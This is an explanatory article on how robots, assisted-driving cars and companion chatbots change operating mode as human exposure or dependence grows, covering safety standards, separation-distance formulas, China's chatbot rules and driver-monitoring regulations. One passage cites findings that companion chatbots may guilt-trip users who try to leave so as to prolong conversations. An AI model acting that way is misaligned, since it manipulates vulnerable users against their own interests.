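# How autonomous AI systems should change operating mode when people become more exposed to them or more dependent on them

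## Operating modes, safe states, and what counts as exposure and dependence

An operating mode is a defined state that fixes what an autonomous system may do: run in full, run within tighter limits, run only under supervision, or stay off. Engineers have long built machines that change mode when a part breaks. A newer practice is to build systems that change mode when people come too close, stay too long, or begin to need the system more than is good for them. Factory robots, cars and chatbots now all have such triggers, and people disagree about what should happen when one is activated.

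On a factory floor, a scanner measures the distance between a robot arm and the nearest worker. When a worker comes within a set distance, the arm automatically slows from full speed to a crawl. The set distance is a threshold, the value of a measured quantity that triggers a change, and the drop in speed is a mode change. The worker can also press a red stop button at any time. This is an example of human override, the power to interrupt, correct or stop a system in any mode.

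A car that keeps itself in its lane uses sensors to judge the driver's attention, either from the hands on the steering wheel or from a camera facing the seat. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes one such system that may alert an inattentive driver and switch itself off within five seconds. This mode change hands control from the system to the driver, and the handover lasts until the driver is ready. Some designs cap the force that the lane-keeping motor can put on the steering, so that the driver can always override it by turning the wheel.

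A chatbot can judge exposure and dependence only from the time a user spends with it and from the conversation. In China, companion chatbots must now remind users after more than two hours of continuous use, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The reminder itself does not restrict the service. The same rules also require a pop-up when the system detects signs of dependency, and intervention when it detects extreme distress. An earlier draft also covered override by requiring services offering emotional companionship to end the interaction as soon as the user asked, even if the user only typed a keyword, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

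The arm, the car and the chatbot are all working as their makers intended when they change mode, which makes it harder to say what mode they should change to.

### Safe states and the transfer of control

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a safe state as a "state that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". It is a technical specification, numbered TS 8200, from the two main international standards bodies. Every other state is unsafe, and a note specifies that this includes uncertain states. If dirt covers the scanner and nobody can establish where the worker is, the arm is not in a safe state, even if the worker went home an hour ago.

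That rule is easy to apply when a sensor either works or doesn't. It is harder to apply to deep learning, because nobody can list all of a model's possible outputs in advance, and ISO/IEC accept that these systems can always have unidentified states. It is harder still when the uncertainty is about people, since a chatbot provider rarely knows for certain whether a given user has become dependent. Taken literally, the rule would class a large share of ordinary conversations as unsafe, so anyone who applies it to chatbots has to decide how much doubt counts as uncertainty.

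Safety in this sense is also separate from working properly. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan because it mispredicted the risk of default. The system has failed to operate as specified but has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also do everything in its specification and still be unsafe.

The same document defines control transfer as the process by which a system's controller changes. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent, such as a driver or perhaps a separate supervising program. The transfer has two parts. In disengagement, a controller releases a set of control points, which are the parts of the interface through which anyone can direct the system, such as a switch or a software function. In engagement, a controller takes over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation. The definitions do not guarantee that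 the two happen together. Becker and colleagues' list of hazards for lane centering includes a gap between them, when neither the driver nor the vehicle controls the car's position in the lane.

The cost of control covers the resources someone spends in exercising control, such as time and energy, and its external effects, such as side effects on the surroundings. For the robot arm, the cost is mostly a few seconds of lost production. For a chatbot that breaks off a conversation, it may be a moment's irritation for the user, or a good deal more if the user was in distress. ISO/IEC warn, with manufacturing in mind, that some side effects of a change of state cannot be undone, and this applies at least as well to effects on people.

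Car engineers use a looser definition of safety. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, a safe state is an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any system that "does not pose an unreasonable risk". An event can count as unsafe under one wording but not the other. "Unwanted consequences" include a user's misery at losing a chatbot. "Unreasonable risk" allows for some harm, and harm in ISO 26262 means injury or damage to health, so a lost skill or a lost day's business would not count.

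### Fail-safe, degraded and fail-operational designs

Designs differ in how much of the service continues after a mode change. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a safe state, usually a standstill or shutdown. A degraded mode maintains the function with lower performance or tighter limits, as when a car engine enters "limp home" mode and the driver finishes the trip slowly. A fail-operational system keeps an essential function running after a fault because stopping would be dangerous.

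Stolte and colleagues define these distinctions formally. For any combination of faults *f*, they give a system an operability score *o(f)*. The score is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 otherwise. A system that scores 0 is fail-safe. A system that scores 1 is fail-degraded if its remaining performance is below nominal, the level expected with no faults, and fail-operational if that performance is at or above nominal. This definition of "fail-operational" is stricter than most, since other engineers also apply the term to systems that keep only a minimal service.

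The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues describe a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. One motor develops a fault and stops producing torque, so that motor is fail-safe. But it can stop safely only if the other motor can still steer the car well enough to drive safely. If the other motor can do the whole job, the steering as a whole is fail-operational; if it can do only part of the job, but enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded.

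Stopping can also be unsafe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car brings itself to when it cannot finish a trip, but Stolte and colleagues point out that this state may still carry an unacceptable level of risk. Becker and colleagues list stopping in the traffic lane among the possible safe states of a lane-centering system. They concede that it might otherwise be considered unsafe, but count it as safe because it is better than letting a malfunctioning system continue at full speed.

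These terms were developed to deal with faults, but crossing an exposure limit is not a fault. Sofi (2026) writes in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* that when a lonely teenager grows attached to a character that remembers personal details and responds with simulated empathy, the product is working as intended. The terms are still useful if we remember that the trigger is different, because after any mode change we can ask how much of the service is left and whether the people around it are all right.

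### Three kinds of exposure, three kinds of dependence

Exposure is how much contact people have with a system, and designers and regulators measure it in at least three ways. Closeness is physical distance, which for a robot arm changes from second to second. Duration is the measure used in China's two-hour rule, which five government agencies published on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Reach is the number of people in contact with a system. Under the draft of the Chinese rules, a provider with more than one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have had to submit a security assessment to the regulator, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Crossing that threshold would have changed the company's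 obligations without necessarily changing how the chatbot behaved.

Dependence is the degree to which a person or organisation would be worse off, or unable to cope, if the system went away.

Emotional dependence has driven most of the law on chatbots. Sofi describes how Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, formed an obsessive attachment to a bot on the companion service Character.AI before his death by suicide. The Chinese draft tried to set a threshold for emotional dependence. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, as far as privacy allowed, and to intervene if they found "extreme emotions or addiction".

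People can also become dependent on a system by losing the skill to do a task it has been doing for them. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing a feature for its chatbot Claude aimed partly at this problem. If someone uses Claude unusually intensively or begins to rely on it too much, a notice may suggest taking a break or trying some of the tasks unaided, according to *Používáte AI až moc?* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site Letem světem Applem.

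A person can be operationally dependent on a system without being attached to it or having lost any skill. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) analyses driverless vehicles, which have no human driver to take over. Some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who feels nothing for the car and never learned to drive still needs the system to keep working until the car has stopped somewhere sensible.

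Exposure and dependence often occur together, but not always. A visitor crossing a factory floor is highly exposed to the robot arm but doesn't depend on it. Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day to keep a complicated set of medicines straight has little exposure but could be seriously harmed if it failed. Because both spend little time with the system, a threshold based on hours of use would miss them.

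### How car engineers rate a hazard

Under ISO 26262, road-vehicle engineers combine three ratings for each hazardous event: severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, which has a narrower meaning here than in the cases above, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would matter. It runs from E0 to E4. Fast driving on a divided highway rates E4 because it takes up more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability depends on what the people involved, especially the driver, can do in time to avoid the harm. It runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

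Together the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the parts concerned. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For hazards of severity S3, the levels in Becker and colleagues' study are these:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
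|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, finds the level by adding the three ratings, provided none of them is zero. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a fault lets a car drift off a fast road towards a solid obstacle. Severity is S3 and exposure is E4. If almost any driver would steer back, controllability is C1, the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the level is B. With C2 the sum is 9 and the level is C. If the driver can do little or nothing, controllability is C3, the sum is 10, and the level is D. Only the driver's ability to respond differs between these cases. By Schildbach's figures, that difference lowers the manufacturer's target for dangerous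 random hardware failures from 100 per billion hours at level B to 10 at level D.

Becker and colleagues found this jump in a real function, lane centering. They rated its unexpected loss at B where the design keeps the driver engaged, and at D where the driver may have stopped paying attention. They included the inattentive driver because people were reportedly misusing such systems despite the warnings in the owner's manual. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) makes the general point that drivers become less available to help as automation increases, which pushes some systems to higher ratings. Schildbach goes further and puts controllability at C3 as a rule from automation level 3 upward, where the car drives and the human is at most on call. The person in the seat may be blind, disabled, or untrained as a driver.

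A user who could once take over and no longer can belongs in the C3 column with them. But a rating made at the design stage takes the user's ability as given. If years of use reduce that ability, the hazard moves from B towards D, while the product is still built to B. Its makers could build to D from the start, try to keep users in practice, or cut exposure. In the table, cutting exposure by one class lowers the level as much as improving controllability by one class, so E3 with C3 gives level C, as does E4 with C2. This equivalence is only rough, because the classes are broad bands that engineers assign by judgement.

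Where no driver exists at all, something else has to fill the driver's place in the rating. Shinde and colleagues propose two substitutes. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a fallback mechanism in time, without creating new dangers, and they grade it from 0, a seamless and fully redundant transfer, to 3, no workable fallback. Predictability is how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate its movements. Poor predictability adds a penalty of one or two classes, so that the combined controllability is

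*C* = min(3, *T* + penalty).

A vehicle would be rated C2 if it had a reliable degraded fallback (*T* = 1) but cyclists misread what it was about to do in some situations (a penalty of 1). Shinde and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and it does not replace the standard's own rating. They also insist on grading the fallback the vehicle can achieve on a given road, because a plan to pull onto the shoulder is of little use when the shoulder is blocked.

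ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics, so a companion chatbot has no integrity level or controllability (C) rating. But the reasoning behind the C rating still applies, because the harm caused by withdrawing a system depends partly on what the user can still do without it.

### When "off" stops being safe

For most machines, the safe choice when in doubt is to switch off. Schildbach argues that ISO 26262, as first written, rests on the tacit assumption that a vehicle reaches a safe state once a faulty function has switched off. This assumption is sound for a car with a driver holding the wheel, but it fails for an automated vehicle because nobody else is steering. In Becker and colleagues' list of safe states, immediate disengagement is available only where the driver is engaged, and every other case needs a period of notice, a reduced mode, or a controlled stop.

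Their analysis also lists, as an unsafe control action, the system disengaging while the driver is not engaged in driving. Lane-centering systems then on the market did this by design in response to an inattentive driver, which could leave nobody in control of the car.

Dependence on a chatbot can create the same problem, though more slowly and with less agreement about the harm. If a user has arranged much of their emotional life around a companion, switching it off has unwanted consequences, so "off" is not a safe state by the wording of TS 8200. The Chinese draft partly reflected this concern. It required providers to handle shutdowns and disruptions transparently and responsibly, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Leaving the companion on may not be safe either, if each further month makes the user less able to do without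 it. In that case there may be no safe state available, and switching the companion off does more harm the longer it is delayed.

There are four views on what a system should do at that point. The first is that it should stop or restrict itself at a fixed limit, because only a firm limit reliably protects people. The second is that it should warn users first and tighten restrictions in steps, so that most can adjust before they lose anything. The third is that it should hand control to a person, who can weigh factors that no threshold captures. The fourth is that it should keep a reduced service running, because people who cannot cope without the system are better off with a poorer version than with none.

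## The case for stopping or restricting the system at a fixed limit

Supporters of fixed limits want someone outside the situation to choose a number in advance, because the people involved often can't judge well when a system should stop, or have an interest in keeping it running. A worker with their back to a robot arm can't tell how close it is. A teenager three hours into a conversation with an AI companion is a poor judge of whether to continue, and the company that runs the companion benefits if the conversation goes on. Inspectors can also check whether the system stopped at the chosen number.

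This argument is most convincing on the factory floor, where the number comes out of a calculation.

### How a robot arm keeps its distance

Speed and separation monitoring lets people and a moving robot share a space without touching. Sensors measure the gap to the nearest person, and the robot must always be able to stop before that gap closes. The method comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and concluded that the move made supplementary methods mandatory. The distance formulas are now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow them.

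The smallest permitted gap is called the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines it as the minimum distance at which the robot can still brake to a halt before a collision. It is a sum of six parts:

distance = person's travel + robot's travel before braking + robot's stopping distance + intrusion allowance + uncertainty about the person's position + uncertainty about the robot's position

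The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it (*Safe physical HRI*, 2019).

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The installer allows 20 centimetres for intrusion and 10 centimetres for the two uncertainties together.

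| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm's stopping distance | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | assumed | 0.20 |
| Both position uncertainties | assumed | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

The formula for stopping distance divides by two because an arm that slows evenly travels, on average, at half its starting speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 metres per second as the walking speed to assume when nobody monitors the person's speed. More than half of the total distance comes from the person's walking, so even a robot with excellent brakes needs a lot of room.

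In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) study cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm runs at its normal speed while the warning field is clear. Once a person enters it, the arm slows in proportion to their remaining distance from the protective field, and it comes to a monitored stop when they reach that field's edge. If the protective field ended at 1.19 metres and the warning field at 2.19 metres, the arm would move at half speed when a person stood at 1.69 metres. Bajrami and colleagues kept the slowdown linear, although more elaborate methods exist, partly because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing.

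The new standard also makes the limit harder to tamper with. Hartmann and colleagues point to its section on safety settings, which calls for protection against unauthorised changes and for checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. A shift manager should not be able to reduce the field by 30 centimetres to speed up work.

### What a fixed distance costs

An installer can fix the distance at the worst case or have the system recalculate it as the robot moves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) took the second approach. Its software surrounds each segment of the arm with an imaginary sphere, recalculates the spheres ten times a second, and enlarges them as the arm speeds up. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. If the arm in the worked example slows to 0.25 metres per second with the same brakes,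 the distance it needs falls from 1.19 metres to about 0.61. The limit is still fixed in the sense that matters to its supporters, because the formula and its constants are set in advance and nobody on the floor can change them.

Most working cells are less flexible. Bajrami and colleagues explain that engineers set the field when they commission the cell, because they have to validate every configuration during acceptance testing. A large field lets the arm move fast, but people passing through it repeatedly force the arm to stop and restart. A small field avoids those stops but requires the arm to run more slowly or brake harder.

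To find a better field size, Bajrami and colleagues put cameras in cells at two companies and recorded where people stood over several shifts. Workers kept mostly to a compact area in front of the fixture. In one cell, the field could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The cameras could not change the field automatically, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposed change first.

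Even with that gain, the companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests, because any change required a new risk assessment. The research team could not recruit any customers beyond the first two. In a survey of German system integrators cited by the team, only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. So a fixed limit does hold up under commercial pressure, at least here, but much the same reluctance also hinders well-founded improvements.

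A fixed limit can also become unsafe over time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose required distance from people starts at about 1.90 metres. Its reaction time then lengthens by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens, and its sensor uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. These changes raise the required distance to 2.86 metres, with weaker braking alone adding 0.70 metres. A person standing 2 metres away, who was safe when engineers approved the robot cell, is now 0.86 metres too close. A fixed limit therefore protects people only while someone keeps measuring the quantities it is based on.

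### China's rules for companion chatbots

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, the source of the two-hour reminder, are probably the fullest attempt so far to write such limits into chatbot law. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. The main triggers below come from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the Measures.

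| Trigger | What the provider must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A clear threat to the user's life or health, or a major financial loss | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact | 13 |
| The user is a minor | Offer no virtual relatives or partners, and switch to a minor mode or take other prescribed measures | 14 |
| The user is under 14 | Obtain a guardian's consent for any other companion service | 14 |
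| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI | 18 |
| More than two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time | 18 |
| The user asks to leave | Stop the service promptly | 19 |
| One million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | Carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial regulator | 22 |
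| A major safety risk in the service | Take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep records | 24 |

Of these triggers, an outsider can check hours of use, user numbers and requests to leave with little room for dispute, and can check age if the provider has verified it. Dependence and "major" risk require judgement, and the provider judges them first.

English-language summaries differ on who receives the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties that apply where a user shows signs of dependence, while 杨 (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, presents it as a separate duty towards any user. The wording of Article 18 supports 杨. One sentence requires the notice about AI content for users who show signs of excessive dependence. The next requires a reminder each time continuous use exceeds two hours and sets no condition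 about dependence, so the reminder applies to everyone. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the earlier draft had no such condition either, though its reminder was a slightly stronger prompt to take a break.

The Measures do not cap adults' hours. After the reminder, an adult can continue for another two hours and then dismiss the next one, although Xinhua described the rules as requiring platforms to "limit excessive use". Minor mode must include time limits and regular reminders of reality, and guardians must be able to block particular characters and restrict spending. The Measures set the age line and ban virtual partners for minors, but Article 14 leaves the number of hours to the settings.

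The exit rule is the firmest stop in the Measures, and the user triggers it. As in the draft, typing a keyword is enough to leave, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. This addresses a problem described in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), where the researcher Xin Yanyan cites findings that companion chatbots may respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty. But the exit rule doesn't help users who don't want to leave, and they are the people supporters of fixed limits worry about most.

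How well the rules withstand commercial pressure depends on the penalties. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion), which would be negligible for a big platform, and it applies only where a violation has endangered life or health and done harm. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a service to close, which are far more serious threats. By the time the rules took effect, several large platforms had announced that they were suspending companion features. Provincial regulators review the safety assessments each year and can inspect a provider on site.

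### Character.AI and the age line

In October 2025 Character.AI, the companion service that Sewell Setzer used, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it gave them a daily time limit, which began at two hours and was due to shrink. Unlike the Chinese reminder, this limit ended chat for the day once the time ran out. Minors could still use characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories, so the later step was not the complete ban that Sofi describes.

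An age limit fits the argument for fixed limits well because it can be applied without a 15-year-old recognising an unhealthy attachment or the company finding one in the chat logs. But the company has to know users' ages. Under the Chinese rules, providers must identify minors while protecting their privacy and give wrongly classified users a way to appeal, which implies that the drafters expect some mistakes.

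An age limit does not protect people just above it. Sofi calls Character.AI's ban good liability management but a poor solution, because the product remains the same for adults who may be just as vulnerable. A lonely user who loses the companion at 17 can have it back, unchanged, at 18. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, similarly fault the Chinese Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and would add the user's mental condition. That would probably protect more of the people who need it, but someone would have to assess each user's state of mind, and the rule would lose much of the appeal of a fixed limit.

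### Thresholds on the number of users

Limits on distance, hours or age depend on one person's situation, but a threshold on user numbers applies to the whole service. Nobody's own exposure changes when a service gains its 100,000th monthly user. The total harm does grow with the number of users, though, so a small design flaw can become a public matter. Suppose a companion service seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. The provider should expect about one case every ten months with 1,000 users, and ten a month with 100,000.

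A provider that crosses the Chinese threshold must assess its safety measures, its handling of users in crisis, and its users' ages and hours of use. The chatbot changes mode only if the assessment leads someone to alter the product.

The European Union sets a much higher threshold than China's 100,000 monthly users. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large". Its duties then include yearly risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks found, and independent audits. The EU threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, whereas China's is roughly one person in 14,000. China's threshold would therefore cover a fairly small start-up, while the EU's applies to only a few very large services.

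Chatbots fit the European categories awkwardly because the top tier was written for platforms and search engines. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold of 45 million. Even so, the European Commission must designate the service before the extra duties apply, and they begin four months after it notifies the provider. A companion app with two million users would stay far below the threshold however attached those users became. User numbers are a reasonable guide to how much scrutiny a company should get, but they are almost no help in deciding when a particular conversation should end.

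### A distance has physics behind it, and two hours does not

In the robot formula, changing the braking time changes the required distance by a known amount. No comparable formula produces the two-hour figure in the Chinese Measures. The drafters could have chosen 90 minutes or three hours, and nothing in the Measures would show that either was a mistake. This is the most serious objection to carrying fixed limits over from robots to chatbots.

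The robot calculation also depends on judgement. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at 0.8 metres per second, half the usual figure, because the workspace was small, and calculates a distance of about 0.35 metres. The same assumption would reduce the distance in the worked example from 1.19 metres to 0.87. The robot standard also allows an alternative method in which the robot may touch people with limited force, and it lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues note that this list is in an informative annex, which is not binding in the way the distance formulas are.

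Anyone who doubts a robot's protective distance can test it by running the arm, triggering a stop and measuring how far the arm travels, but a provider cannot run a similar test on a two-hour limit on use. It is also unclear whether time spent is the right quantity to measure.

Defenders of the two-hour rule can concede that the number is imperfect and still want the rule, because it can be enforced. An inspector can chat with a companion app for just over two hours and see whether the reminder appears. There is no such test for the duty to notice signs of dependence, and a provider that missed them can always reply that they were unclear. Xin Yanyan argues that the principles behind the Measures need to become "executable and auditable technical code", and a timer is about as close to that as a chatbot rule can get. Sofi adds that a timer works without analysing anyone's messages and works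 directly against the commercial interest in longer sessions.

Even a rule based on a timer needs careful drafting. Article 18 does not define continuous use, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute break resets the clock. If it does, someone could talk to a companion for most of the day in stretches of an hour and fifty minutes and never see a reminder. Someone who switches between two apps could avoid the reminder without taking a break. Regulators can fix the first problem by defining continuous use. Fixing the second would require providers to share information about their users, which would give up the privacy advantage of a timer.

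The reply about enforcement shows that a provider can be made to comply, but not that compliance helps anyone. That has to be judged from the evidence on time limits. The harm from a badly chosen limit depends on what happens when a user reaches it. If two hours is the wrong number and the system only shows a reminder, a user who was doing fine loses a few seconds. If it locks the account, the same error could cut off someone who was relying on the conversation. A robot arm can stop abruptly because a needless stop only loses production time. The stronger the action a chatbot takes at its limit, the better the reasons for the number have to be. The Chinese rules mostly follow this principle, since they attach only a reminder to the timer and leave suspension to a judgement about major risk. The exception is the ban on virtual partners for minors, a severe restriction based only on age.

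## The case for warning first and tightening in steps

Supporters of gradual steps believe that most heavy use does no harm and that adults are entitled to choose it. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours may be practising Portuguese, and a driver who looks away from the road is usually checking something and will soon look back. Supporters therefore want the first response to a crossed threshold to be mild enough that a false alarm hardly matters, and they want the system to restrict people only after they have ignored its warnings.

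When the harm is rare, a mild first step is better because most of the people flagged can be false alarms. Suppose a companion service has 10,000 users, 100 of them harmfully dependent. Its detector flags 90 of those 100, but also 5% of everyone else, or 495 people. If every flag locked an account, the provider would wrongly cut off more than five people for each dependent user it flagged. A reminder would only interrupt them.

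That is a good argument for starting gently, but it doesn't show that the later steps work. They protect people only if those at risk respond to a warning, or if ignoring one is a reliable sign that something is wrong. Cars are the best place to check this, because regulators have set a deadline for each step and researchers have filmed drivers responding to the alerts.

### From a first request to a full stop

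The original version of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver remains responsible. It explains that these cars must monitor their drivers because people trust a better system more and supervise it less closely.

The car gives the driver three kinds of message. A hands-on request is a visual prompt to hold the wheel. An eyes-on request is a prompt to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well. A direct control alert is an instruction to take over the steering immediately. If the driver still does not react, the car begins a "driver unavailability response" and brings itself to a stop.

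The version with the first series of amendments, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), sets a deadline for each step at speeds above 10 km/h. Added together, the deadlines give these latest times, in seconds after the driver looks away or lets go:

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 | 5 | 10 |
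| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Direct control alert | 13 | no deadline | no deadline |
| Driver unavailability response | 18 | 25 | 30 |

Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip steps. At 100 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in the 18 seconds before it has to begin its own response.

A quick glance at the road does not restore the full five seconds. If a driver looks back after an eyes-on request and then looks away again for one second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. Manufacturers must also handle repeated short glances, for example by requiring a longer look at the road before the car counts the driver as attentive.

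Drivers who keep lapsing lose the system for at least 30 minutes. The lock-out follows one unavailability response, two direct control alerts for prolonged inattention, or three stronger requests within half an hour. The 2024 version required a lock-out only after more than one unavailability response, and that lock-out ended when the driver next restarted the car. The 30 minutes now count only while the car is switched on, so a quick restart no longer ends the lock-out.

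The same amendments let a car drop its hands-on requests on motorways at speeds up to 130 km/h. In exchange, the deadline for the first eyes-on request shortens as speed rises. Between 60 and 130 km/h it is

*t* = 5 − 1.5 × (*v* − 60) ÷ 70,

where *t* is in seconds and *v* is the speed in km/h. At 130 km/h the driver gets 3.5 seconds. The car still travels about 126 metres in that time, compared with 83 metres in the five seconds allowed at 60 km/h, so the shorter deadline only partly makes up for the speed.

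The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, thinks the first request comes too late. Its *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A two-second alarm would catch more of those glances, but it would also go off whenever a driver took slightly too long to read the navigation screen, and drivers would probably start to ignore it.

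A UN committee adopted a second series of amendments to the rules in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the proposal as strengthening driver monitoring but also letting cars start manoeuvres themselves in more situations, including off the motorway. When China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, the chair of the drafting group replied, without answering the question, that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

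ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) raises the further objection that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes in the 2024 version that current monitoring cannot directly detect this. The car must issue an eyes-on request if the driver's gaze stays fixed for too long, which may catch some drivers whose minds have wandered.

### Tesla's strikes and suspensions

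Tesla's cars keep a record of a driver's lapses from one week to the next, which the UN regulation does not require. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, describes the system as of 2026. A cabin camera monitors the driver, and the car issues increasingly urgent warnings if they look away or ignore requests to touch the wheel. If they ignore the warnings, the feature switches off for the rest of the drive. If they still do not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

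Each such switch-off counts as a "strikeout". After five, the car suspends both Full Self-Driving and Autosteer, its simpler lane-keeping feature, for a week. Cruise control and the active safety features keep working. The count is per car, so one inattentive driver can lose the features for the whole household.

Strikeouts also expire if the driver goes long enough without another. In September 2025, Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reported that the company had halved this period from seven days to 3.5. Under the seven-day rule, a driver who struck out every four days would have reached five strikeouts, and a suspension, 16 days after the first. The same driver could now strike out about 90 times a year and never be suspended.

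Forgiving strikeouts makes sense if they are mostly isolated mistakes, but less sense for a driver who strikes out twice a week, because that pattern is the best evidence that the warnings are not working. Drivers can check in a menu how many strikeouts they have left, which is fair to them but makes it easier to treat the remaining ones as an allowance.

InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* reports that Tesla continues to bill subscribers while their access to Full Self-Driving is suspended. Tesla therefore has no immediate financial reason to avoid suspending drivers, although repeated suspensions might eventually lead them to cancel.

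### What drivers learn from the alerts

The best evidence on how people respond comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The cars ran Autopilot, an earlier system that judged attention only from small turning forces on the steering wheel. It first showed an icon and a flashing blue light, then added beeps, and finally sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

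The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. In 98% of cases they responded before the first beep, after about three seconds on average. Their behaviour changed over the month:

| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Alerts that escalated further | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Lock-outs also fell, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. A supporter of gradual steps can fairly call this a success. The drivers learned what the first alert meant and acted on it, so the car rarely had to use the harsher steps.

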